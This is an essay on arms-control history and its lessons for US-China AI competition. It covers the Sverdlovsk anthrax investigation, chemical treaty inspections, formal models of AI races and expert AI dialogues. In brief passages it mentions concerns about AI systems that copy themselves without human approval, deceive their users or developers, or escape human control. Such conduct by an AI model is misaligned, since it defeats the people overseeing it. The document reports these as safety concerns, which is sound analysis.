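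The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons, to help assess the evidence. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls noticing that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, and thinking that a road might explain it. He was more impressed that people had kept falling ill for six weeks. Textbooks gave an incubation period of about a week, so a single passing cloud should have caused a much shorter outbreak, whereas people could have kept bad meat in their refrigerators. He thought the Soviet explanation might be true, and that he could find out only by going there.

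Soviet officials withdrew one invitation after their forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In August 1986, with help from the secretary-general of Pugwash, Meselson finally met four doctors in Moscow who had worked on the outbreak. An American embassy cable, *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson*, records that he could not know whether their story was true, but that it seemed coherent and he didn't feel the doctors were following a script.

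In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented their account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak to more than 200 American specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. On 13 April, during the tour, an intelligence officer reported on the talks to the deputy director of Central Intelligence in a memorandum, Einsel's *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988). The doctors' account was false, even though personal contact had produced a shared account and carried it to officials, as the hopeful view expects.

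That September, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". Meselson now regrets not making clear that he was reporting the Soviet explanation without necessarily believing it. A cable from the US Embassy in Moscow supports him, since he had told diplomats earlier that year that the story was plausible but that its truth was a separate question. But his article also questioned the strength of the American case, so readers could reasonably think he had taken a side.

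Meanwhile, Soviet officials decided at a high level to keep blaming natural causes, according to an internal note from December 1989 that Hoffman published. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the matter was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day.

Meselson's hosts had chosen the four doctors he met in 1986, all of them based in Moscow. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, later said that he and his colleagues had understood at once that the meat story was "utter nonsense", as the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* reports. KGB agents had taken medical records from his office.

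The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 let Meselson go to Sverdlovsk. By his account, he needed an invitation from someone local, and remembered that an American physicist, Don Ellis, had been working there on an exchange between the two countries' academies at the time of the outbreak. When Meselson telephoned, Ellis's former colleague from the city happened to be in Ellis's office and offered to arrange the invitation. This is a rare documented case of a tie from unrelated research helping arms control, though it depended heavily on luck.

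The team visited in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they worked without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives, friends and survivors to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979. The team checked the answers against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes.

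The investigators could place 66 patients on a map, and 60 of them had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five patients who normally lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes in the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of that Monday but rarely came from that direction during the rest of the month. The first people fell ill on Wednesday 4 April.

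Experiments on monkeys showed that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so one cloud could make people ill over a long period. This resolved the problem that had misled Meselson in 1980. A Russian official also objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the site. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind. But the cloud also widened and passed over more people, so the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

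President Boris Yeltsin had already told a newspaper in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. The study added evidence that other scientists could check, but it didn't show what the military had been doing at Compound 19. The spores that escaped may have weighed between a few milligrams and almost a gram, an amount that could conceivably have come from research the treaty allows.

Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors from the Moscow meeting, co-wrote the 1994 paper. Much the same contact that had misled Meselson later helped him correct the mistake because he had better access. Soviet officials decided whom he met in 1986, but in 1992 his team could knock on doors. AI researchers visiting a rival's laboratory would be in Meselson's 1986 position if their hosts chose which engineers they met and which test results they saw.

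American intelligence had reached the right conclusion about the leak years earlier, partly with the help of a doctor who had emigrated to Israel. But Meselson had good reason not to take his government's word for it. In the same years, American officials accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin called "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia, and Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the supposed toxin were bee droppings.

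### How governments reached a chemical treaty

Chemical weapons are the best case for the view that scientific contact lowers the risk of an arms race, because scientists worked on verification for two decades before governments reached an agreement. In the 1960s a Pugwash study group tried out inspections of biological laboratories in Eastern and Western Europe. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took over this project and in the early 1970s published a six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare. From 1974 Pugwash held workshops on chemical weapons, which diplomats attended in a private capacity. During the same years, Finnish chemists funded by their government developed ways to identify traces of chemical agents and gave their handbooks to the negotiators.

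Supporters of exchange would predict this sequence. However, the Finnish programme shows that a neutral country could do much of the preparation without the two rivals' chemists working together.

Scientists also carried messages. In January 1988 an officer from the Soviet general staff's arms control directorate told Meselson he was concerned about how new American binary weapons would affect the talks. Such weapons mix two less dangerous chemicals in flight to make a nerve agent. Meselson recalls a Soviet diplomat asking him for the coordinates of the Sverdlovsk laboratory. The Soviet foreign ministry had to report them under the biological treaty's confidence-building measures, but the defence ministry wouldn't supply them.

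Politics determined when the work produced results. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s made the danger obvious, and in 1987 Gorbachev's government accepted the principle of intrusive inspections. That October it showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at Shikhany, the test site that had grown up around Tomka. In September 1989 the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a memorandum in Wyoming committing their governments to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's sites. Each side could then compare the other's figures with its own intelligence before committing to a treaty.

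A few days before the Wyoming meeting, the Australian government brought officials from more than sixty countries together with representatives of the world's chemical industry in Canberra. The companies declared their support for a ban and offered to help work out how to verify it. The industry's position had changed since its lobbying of 1926 because its interests had changed. Poison gas was now a negligible part of the chemical business, and a connection with Iraq's weapons could ruin a company's reputation and bring restrictions on its exports. Meetings such as Canberra still gave companies a chance to influence the rules.

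From the late 1980s, governments also held dozens of trial inspections, mostly at chemical plants in their own countries, and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The trials exposed practical problems, such as deciding how long a visit had to last and which company records inspectors needed. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

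The Soviet Union had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and left them out of the data exchange. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed them in 1992. Russian security officers arrested him and held him for eleven days before he was moved to house arrest. According to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), the prime minister later signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosures a crime. Joshua Lederberg, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, called for Russia to drop the case, arguing that the world would otherwise have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. Colleagues abroad could publicise the case, but the information came from an insider who took a great personal risk.

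### How inspectors protect trade secrets

In a chemical plant, openness and security conflict mostly over trade secrets. The treaty addresses this by limiting what inspectors need to know.

The treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. For routine inspections, it sorts the most relevant chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Companies must declare smaller quantities of the riskier chemicals and face more detailed inspections for them. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a company reports its output only as a range.

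Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, is an ingredient of some inks and a starting material for mustard gas. Suppose a plant declares that it made 40 tonnes last year. Inspectors can account for all of it by adding up 36 tonnes sold to ink makers, 3 in storage and 1 lost as waste, without needing the ink recipe or the price. If the sales records covered only 26 tonnes, they would ask where the other 10 had gone.

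The treaty adds other protections:

- A country and the inspectorate agree in advance which parts of a Schedule 2 plant an inspection will normally cover.
- Inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the treaty. The instrument doesn't identify the company's other ingredients.
- During a challenge inspection, which any member can request at a suspicious site, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. A host that restricts access must try to show by other means that it is complying.

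Diplomats call the last of these managed access. A host could hide a violation with the same measures that protect a trade secret. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government determined to cheat.

### What the two treaties suggest for AI

| | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
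|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | None in the treaty; members later agreed to annual reports, which many don't submit | Weapons, weapons plants and many civilian plants |
| **Inspections** | None | Routine visits by a permanent inspectorate, plus challenge inspections |
| **Results** | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | By 2023 members had destroyed all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, under inspection |
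| **Known failures** | The Soviet programme continued for about twenty years | Russia hid the Novichoks; Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |

The chemical treaty has done better, partly because of its inspections and partly because governments negotiated it as the Cold War was ending, when many of them saw little military value in poison gas. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological programme, because Moscow would probably have refused to sign the 1972 treaty if it had included them.

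Biology is also harder to inspect. A few microbes can grow into a large stock, so counting tonnes doesn't help, and a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. Governments began trying to add a verification protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger defence secrets and commercial information without catching cheats. American drug companies had raised similar concerns about their secrets and so helped prevent verification in biology, although companies had helped make it possible in chemistry.

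AI resembles both fields. Training a large model is more like running a chemical plant, because it uses chips and electricity that inspectors can count. A finished model is more like a microbe, because anyone who has the weights can copy them in minutes, and the copy may fit on a pocket-sized device. Counting is therefore a better way to check a limit on training than a limit on military use.

The chemists' methods for protecting secrets also have plausible counterparts in AI. The self-reporting chips that Daley describes, for example, would work much like an instrument that reports only relevant chemicals. Governments could also hold trial inspections at domestic AI data centres before agreeing on any limit with a rival. They would learn which records matter and what companies need to keep secret, without revealing anything to the rival.

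AI companies have less reason to welcome such inspections than chemical companies had in 1989. Chemical companies could renounce nerve gas without giving up a profitable product, whereas an AI company that agreed to limits on its largest models would restrict its main business. Some AI companies also sell to armed forces. Companies may still accept inspections if the alternative is a ban, a loss of export markets or a public scandal. Governments will have to create those incentives, though scientists can design the inspection procedures.

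## Does knowing more about a rival's progress make a race safer?

Inspections, visits and joint research can give a government some idea of its rival's progress. The weak lasers at Sary Shagan reassured the Americans who saw them, but a government may also learn that its rival is close behind. There are few clean historical comparisons, so economists and political scientists have studied the problem with formal models, which are invented contests with a few exact rules that let researchers calculate what rational rivals would do.

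Most of the models describe a race to a single breakthrough. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone. The models therefore address how dangerous a race is more than how likely it is to start.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that several later models build on. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

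A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The figures below are calculated from the model's simplest case, in which two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1.

**Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Suppose both have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering it by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is the chance that the two capabilities are so close that 0.01 decides the race. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to the team, so it gains 0.01 × *e* × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.01 × ½. Teams stop cutting safety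 when the gain equals the cost:

*e* × *s* = ½, so *s* = 1/(2*e*)

Since *s* can't exceed 1, both teams take every precaution if *e* is 0.5 or less. At *e* = 1 they choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

**Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader is ahead by a known gap, *D*. To overtake it, the laggard must choose a safety level more than *D* below the leader's, so winning is worth less than *s* − *D* to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to compete if the leader's *s* is at most *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. With full enmity and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk is 70%.

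The average risk depends on how often each gap occurs. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and a gap of *D* has a weight of 2(1 − *D*). Multiplying this weight by the risk, 1 − *D*/*e*, and adding up the results for all gaps from 0 to *e* gives an average risk of *e* − *e*²/3. That is 67% at *e* = 1 and 42% at *e* = 0.5. The first figure is easy to check, because at full enmity the leader's safety level equals the gap. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third, so the average safety level is also a third and the average risk is two thirds.

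At full enmity, revealing everything to two completely ignorant teams raises the risk from 50% to 67%. An exchange that reveals capabilities brings the risk below 50% only if it also cuts enmity below about 0.63, the value at which *e* − *e*²/3 equals 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries and joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder trust.

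**Each team knows only its own capability.** Most governments are closer to this position, since they know roughly what their own laboratories can do but have to guess what a rival's can do. A capable team now expects to win, so it takes more care than a weak one. A team with capability *x* chooses a level of care *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so the average risk is 1 − 2/(3(1 + *e*)).

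| Risk of disaster | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.63 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither team knows any capability** | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| **Each knows only its own** | 67% | 59% | 56% |
| **Both know both** | 67% | 50% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that information increases the danger. In this example, however, all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rival's makes no difference to the risk at full enmity and lowers it when enmity is lower.

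This more encouraging result doesn't always hold. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less, the risk at full enmity is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, they take risks whenever they are closely matched, which happens more often than both being weak.

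Much therefore depends on how high enmity is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) criticises a similar model for treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. This criticism is reasonable for the worst disasters, such as nuclear war, but a government may well prefer a smaller disaster, such as an autonomous drone sinking the wrong ship, to losing a war over Taiwan. Enmity would then be above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave aside.

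### How much a small lead counts

In the model above, the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, the chance that a state with a given lead in score wins the race is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50.

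Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who find that they are far apart compete less, because the leader is likely to win anyway. Rivals who find that they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which each also knows its rival's. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, full knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a state that gives up 0.1 of safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%.

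Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Much military AI, such as better target recognition for a drone already in service, is a version of existing technology. High decisiveness by itself would make shared information more dangerous, but the loser of a race to improve an existing technology also gives up less. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that even bitter rivals would take great risks to be first with the next fighter jet.

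Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that accurate information might have prevented the race. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance of the gap was no longer driving the build-up by then.

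The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits the model better. It showed publicly that the gap between the two countries was small, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, then gave it priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of what the rivals knew and how far apart they were, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

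They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the model more like military AI, since both sides will field drones regardless of who develops the best ones. Each state then bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. In the two-team example with full enmity and no information, giving both sides' precautions equal weight halves the safety level to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

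### When the laggard catches up

Research exchange can also change the gap between rivals, because people take their skills with them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens when a trailing state catches up. In its model, a state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. At each stage, the state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

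In one example, each deployment of the newest version of a technology carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying a better-understood older version carries a 1% risk. A laggard has only its newest version to use. It will accept the 11% risk if it is hostile enough to the leader and that version has a fair chance of working. Helping such a laggard catch up would make both countries safer, because it could then get the same performance from an older version at 1% risk. A laggard that is less hostile, or too weak to have much chance of success, would wait instead of deploying. Helping it catch up would increase the shared danger, because a second state would then be deploying a risky technology.

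Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more worried about close races. In their model, two states must each decide whether to race towards AI far more capable than humans or to pause. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they regard a catastrophe as extremely bad. This model differs from that of Stafford and colleagues partly because each state chooses only once. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two level states can hold back because each hopes to win later with a version that is both safe and effective.

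Roussel and colleagues also find that states have more reason to pause when they are unsure whether the technology is possible at all. Joint research could remove that doubt, much as the French paper on fission did in 1939. This could encourage a race even if the research revealed nothing about who was ahead.

Stafford and colleagues' model also suggests that sharing safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states avoid deploying their newest version when the risk of disaster is above about 20% per attempt. If researchers bring the risk down to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of a disaster rises. Further improvements reduce the danger again. A small improvement is less of a problem between bitter enemies, since they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. It is therefore more likely to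 help when the recipient is very hostile, but governments usually choose friendlier research partners.

Stafford and colleagues warn against using these results to justify narrowing or widening the gap between great powers. They think reducing enmity may work better. It is the only change in their model that never increases the danger.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Governments could also trade knowledge for a rival's agreement to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that gives the laggard some of its older discoveries if the laggard stops trying to reach the breakthrough first. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over something old, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

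Both rivals can gain when the leader shares its technology with the laggard. The leader is sure to be first, and the laggard gets knowledge without paying for the research. There are also fewer accidents, because the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

The deal often works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is only one behind would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to keep sharing. Lower stakes can also make agreement harder. If losing is only a quarter as bad in this example, the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share, whatever the gap.

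Sharing knowledge with the laggard can succeed where paying it to stop its research fails. A laggard that takes the money and stops falls further behind, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the offer. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager find that such deals can sometimes survive even if one side can't monitor the other. For example, a laggard gains little from secret research if the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would do serious damage. They still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

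Their real-world case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. However, the treaty was a bargain between the nuclear powers and much weaker states, not between two leading rivals. If Fuhrmann was right, the civilian help also made weapons programmes more likely.

The United States and China would find such a bargain difficult. China would have to accept second place in the technology that mattered most, although its government has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Each country is also ahead in some areas, so it isn't obvious which one should offer the other something in return for restraint. And the offer works only if the leader can withhold what it promises. A published paper is available to everyone whether or not China shows restraint, so ordinary joint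 research can't be what the leader offers.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Rivals that have promised to hold back need information for a different reason, to check whether the other is keeping its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a slower, fixed pace. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms aim to maximise profits, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

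The two firms can hold development to the pace of safety research if each threatens to race as soon as the other speeds up. This threat is weaker if they notice cheating late. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety research moves at half the top speed of development and that each firm sees the other's new models only after six months. A firm that cheated would then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react.

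Faster disclosure doesn't always help. If the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits, both firms race no matter how much they can see of each other's progress. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace even when disclosure is late. In between, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten it.

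Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models firms that can stop developing but can't start again. Neither firm is sure whether the other is the kind that never stops. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will quickly learn its rival has stopped is tempted to carry on and let the rival stop first. Both firms can safely stop immediately only when detection becomes faster still.

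A lead can partly make up for slow detection of cheating, because a follower that cheats must first close the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a follower that relies little on ideas spreading from the leader closes the gap faster. China's growing scientific independence would therefore leave the United States less time to respond to a broken agreement.

The models more consistently support sharing information about whether a rival is keeping a promise than revealing who is ahead. Stafford and Trager point out that Armstrong and colleagues' model can't show the benefit of checking on promises, because its teams choose only once and so can't respond to a broken one.

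### What a joint paper reveals

None of these models shows that exchange makes rivals less hostile. The modeller chooses the level of enmity, so a fall from 1 to 0.63 is an assumption about what exchange might do. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the United States and China, and the direction of the results depends on both.

The models also simplify military competition. Most have a finish line, but armies keep improving their systems and can lead in one use of AI while trailing in another. An army with poor drones may be very good at jamming the enemy's. In the simpler models, information is also true and complete, but real governments bluff, as Khrushchev did, or show visitors only what they want them to see. As a next step for research, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest modelling states that choose what to disclose or spy on.

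Joint papers reveal very little about military capability. A paper on image recognition by authors in Beijing and Boston shows how well a method works on a set of test pictures, but not how many Chinese drones use it, whether the army has trained it on camouflaged tanks, or whether it still works when the camera is covered in mud.

The American co-author may learn somewhat more, such as how quickly the Beijing group works and how many chips it has, which is useful evidence of the general strength of Chinese research. In terms of the two-team example, it helps an outsider estimate the range of China's capability, but each government still knows much more about its own capability than about the other's. Joint papers are therefore unlikely to make the race more dangerous by revealing that it is close, or safer by revealing a wide gap. If they affect the danger, they probably do so by changing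 how hostile the two countries are or by passing on skills.

Official exchanges about testing advanced models could reveal much more. If each government learned exactly how well the other's best model could break into a military network, both would know how close their capabilities were, and that knowledge leads evenly matched rivals to cut corners on safety. They could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold.

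## Do today's expert dialogues on AI reach governments?

Research exchange can make two countries less hostile only if it changes what their officials think or do. The experts best placed to do this meet in a few unofficial dialogues on AI, and the organisers of one believe that one of their ideas became an agreement between presidents. Testing that belief means comparing what the experts had agreed, and when, with what each government already wanted.

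### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The main expert dialogue on military AI links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described the dialogue's origins at a public event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, at a forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

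The members kept the first three rounds confidential. Before the early meetings, each side wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, considers the memos among its most useful products. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers, he argues, they have a reason to rush and skip precautions too, and the memos made that belief harder to defend.

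The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution writes scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident, without revealing which country owns the system. When they meet in person, Americans and Chinese play on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cybersecurity specialist, remembers almost everyone insisting on keeping a human in the loop.

The best-known product is a glossary, first published in August 2024. Each team writes its own half, so readers can compare the definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon: a system that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Chinese half, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follows a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in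 2022. It concentrates on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which must have at least five characteristics: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout the mission, kill regardless of the target or situation, learn in ways that go beyond human prediction, and have "no means to terminate once activated".

Suppose a drone finds a tank and fires at it without human approval, but its operator can call it back by radio. Under the American definition it is an autonomous weapon, but under the Chinese definition it is not "unacceptable", because someone can stop it. A ban on unacceptable weapons would therefore allow this drone and probably most weapons that an army would want to buy, since few commanders want a weapon they can't switch off.

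Negotiators would need to know about this difference before they agreed to ban anything. But the glossary mainly explains what the two governments have already said, because both teams take many of their definitions from official documents. Yaqi Li, in China Focus, calls the glossary more technically precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology, but that can't be true of the many entries that quote the US government. He makes a better point when he complains that there is no procedure for passing the definitions to the American body that sets technical standards.

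The members also publish paired essays under their own names, in which Americans and Chinese respond to one another. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases and asks which causes governments should tackle first. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, proposes in reply that the two militaries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, and that both governments promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. Sun Chenghao objects that the human role in many systems is only "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

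The agenda has changed. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) lists among the topics of the first rounds targets that AI weapons should never attack and a possible agreement not to corrupt each other's training data. By February 2026 the teams were discussing how humans might lose control of AI and how terrorists or criminals might misuse it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). Bessent raised the risk of such misuse three months later. This might be a sign of influence, but concern about terrorists using AI was already widespread, and Fu and Allen's teams had shared it in 2020.

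### The scientists' meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, bring together leading AI researchers, mainly from China and Western countries. Yaqi Li counts five meetings since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross. One concerns systems that copy themselves without human approval. Another concerns AI that helps people develop weapons, by which the scientists mainly meant weapons of mass destruction. They did not try to limit drones or targeting software. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their users or developers. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

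The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. Its 88 signatories, from 11 countries, agreed on which problems in AI safety most need research. Agreeing on a research agenda is easier than agreeing on limits, because it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. The agenda may still help later negotiators, who will need better ways to test and control AI than exist now.

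Neither the red lines nor the Singapore Consensus is about how armies should use AI. The scientists who build AI therefore mostly attend meetings that are separate from the main discussion of military AI.

### Where the nuclear statement of 2024 came from

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue plausibly influenced the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kahl told the Brookings audience that the two teams had already agreed on this principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it.

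The timing is consistent with the expert dialogue having influenced the two governments. When Fu and Allen summarised the first three rounds in December 2020, the teams wanted human oversight of AI weapons in general, but nuclear launch was not among the listed points of agreement. By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams shared an understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents affirmed nearly the same thing seven months later.

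But the American government had adopted the principle in 2022, when Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon. He joined the dialogue after leaving that post, so on the American side a former official may have brought government policy to the experts, rather than the other way round. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department also publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

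The experts are more likely to have influenced Beijing than Washington, because Beijing had more to change. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team. They include two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University and a director at a state think tank. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". People like these could have told Chinese officials that the Americans were serious and that the promise would constrain China little, but there is no public evidence that they did. Neither government appears to have credited the dialogue.

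At the same event, Forrest said that the progress between Biden and Xi had instead come from the publication of the glossary. This is unlikely, because the glossary came out only 11 weeks before the Lima meeting and its American half has no entry on decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Russia may have had more influence than either team. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Vladimir Putin's talk of nuclear war had shaken China, which may help explain the surprise agreement. Both governments also gave up little by making the promise.

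The first official talks on AI, in May 2024, went badly, which also counts against the dialogue. Geopolitechs (2024) records that diplomats from both countries and a White House technology official, Tarun Chhabra, led them. The experts had by then been meeting for more than four years, partly to prepare for such talks, and Chhabra had earlier been a fellow at Brookings. Yet in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a senior member of the American team, calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Sun describes it more favorably, as a "cautious but meaningful step".

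One expert dialogue seems to have succeeded, but others came to nothing. Jiang (2026) describes an earlier American-Chinese dialogue, which included the Carnegie Endowment, on the danger that a cyberattack could disrupt nuclear command. The experts called for attention to the problem, but neither government included their points in its policy. The subject was close to that of the Lima statement, and the participants were similar. However, a military gives up almost nothing by promising not to let AI launch a weapon, while promising not to hack its rival's command networks could mean giving up something it wants.

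R. David Edelman, another American member, similarly says of expert proposals in general that governments "can choose to pick up some of it or not". If governments choose only what suits them, a match between an expert proposal and a later agreement is weak evidence that the experts changed anything. The dialogue probably didn't originate the Lima statement, though it may have made the statement easier for China to accept.

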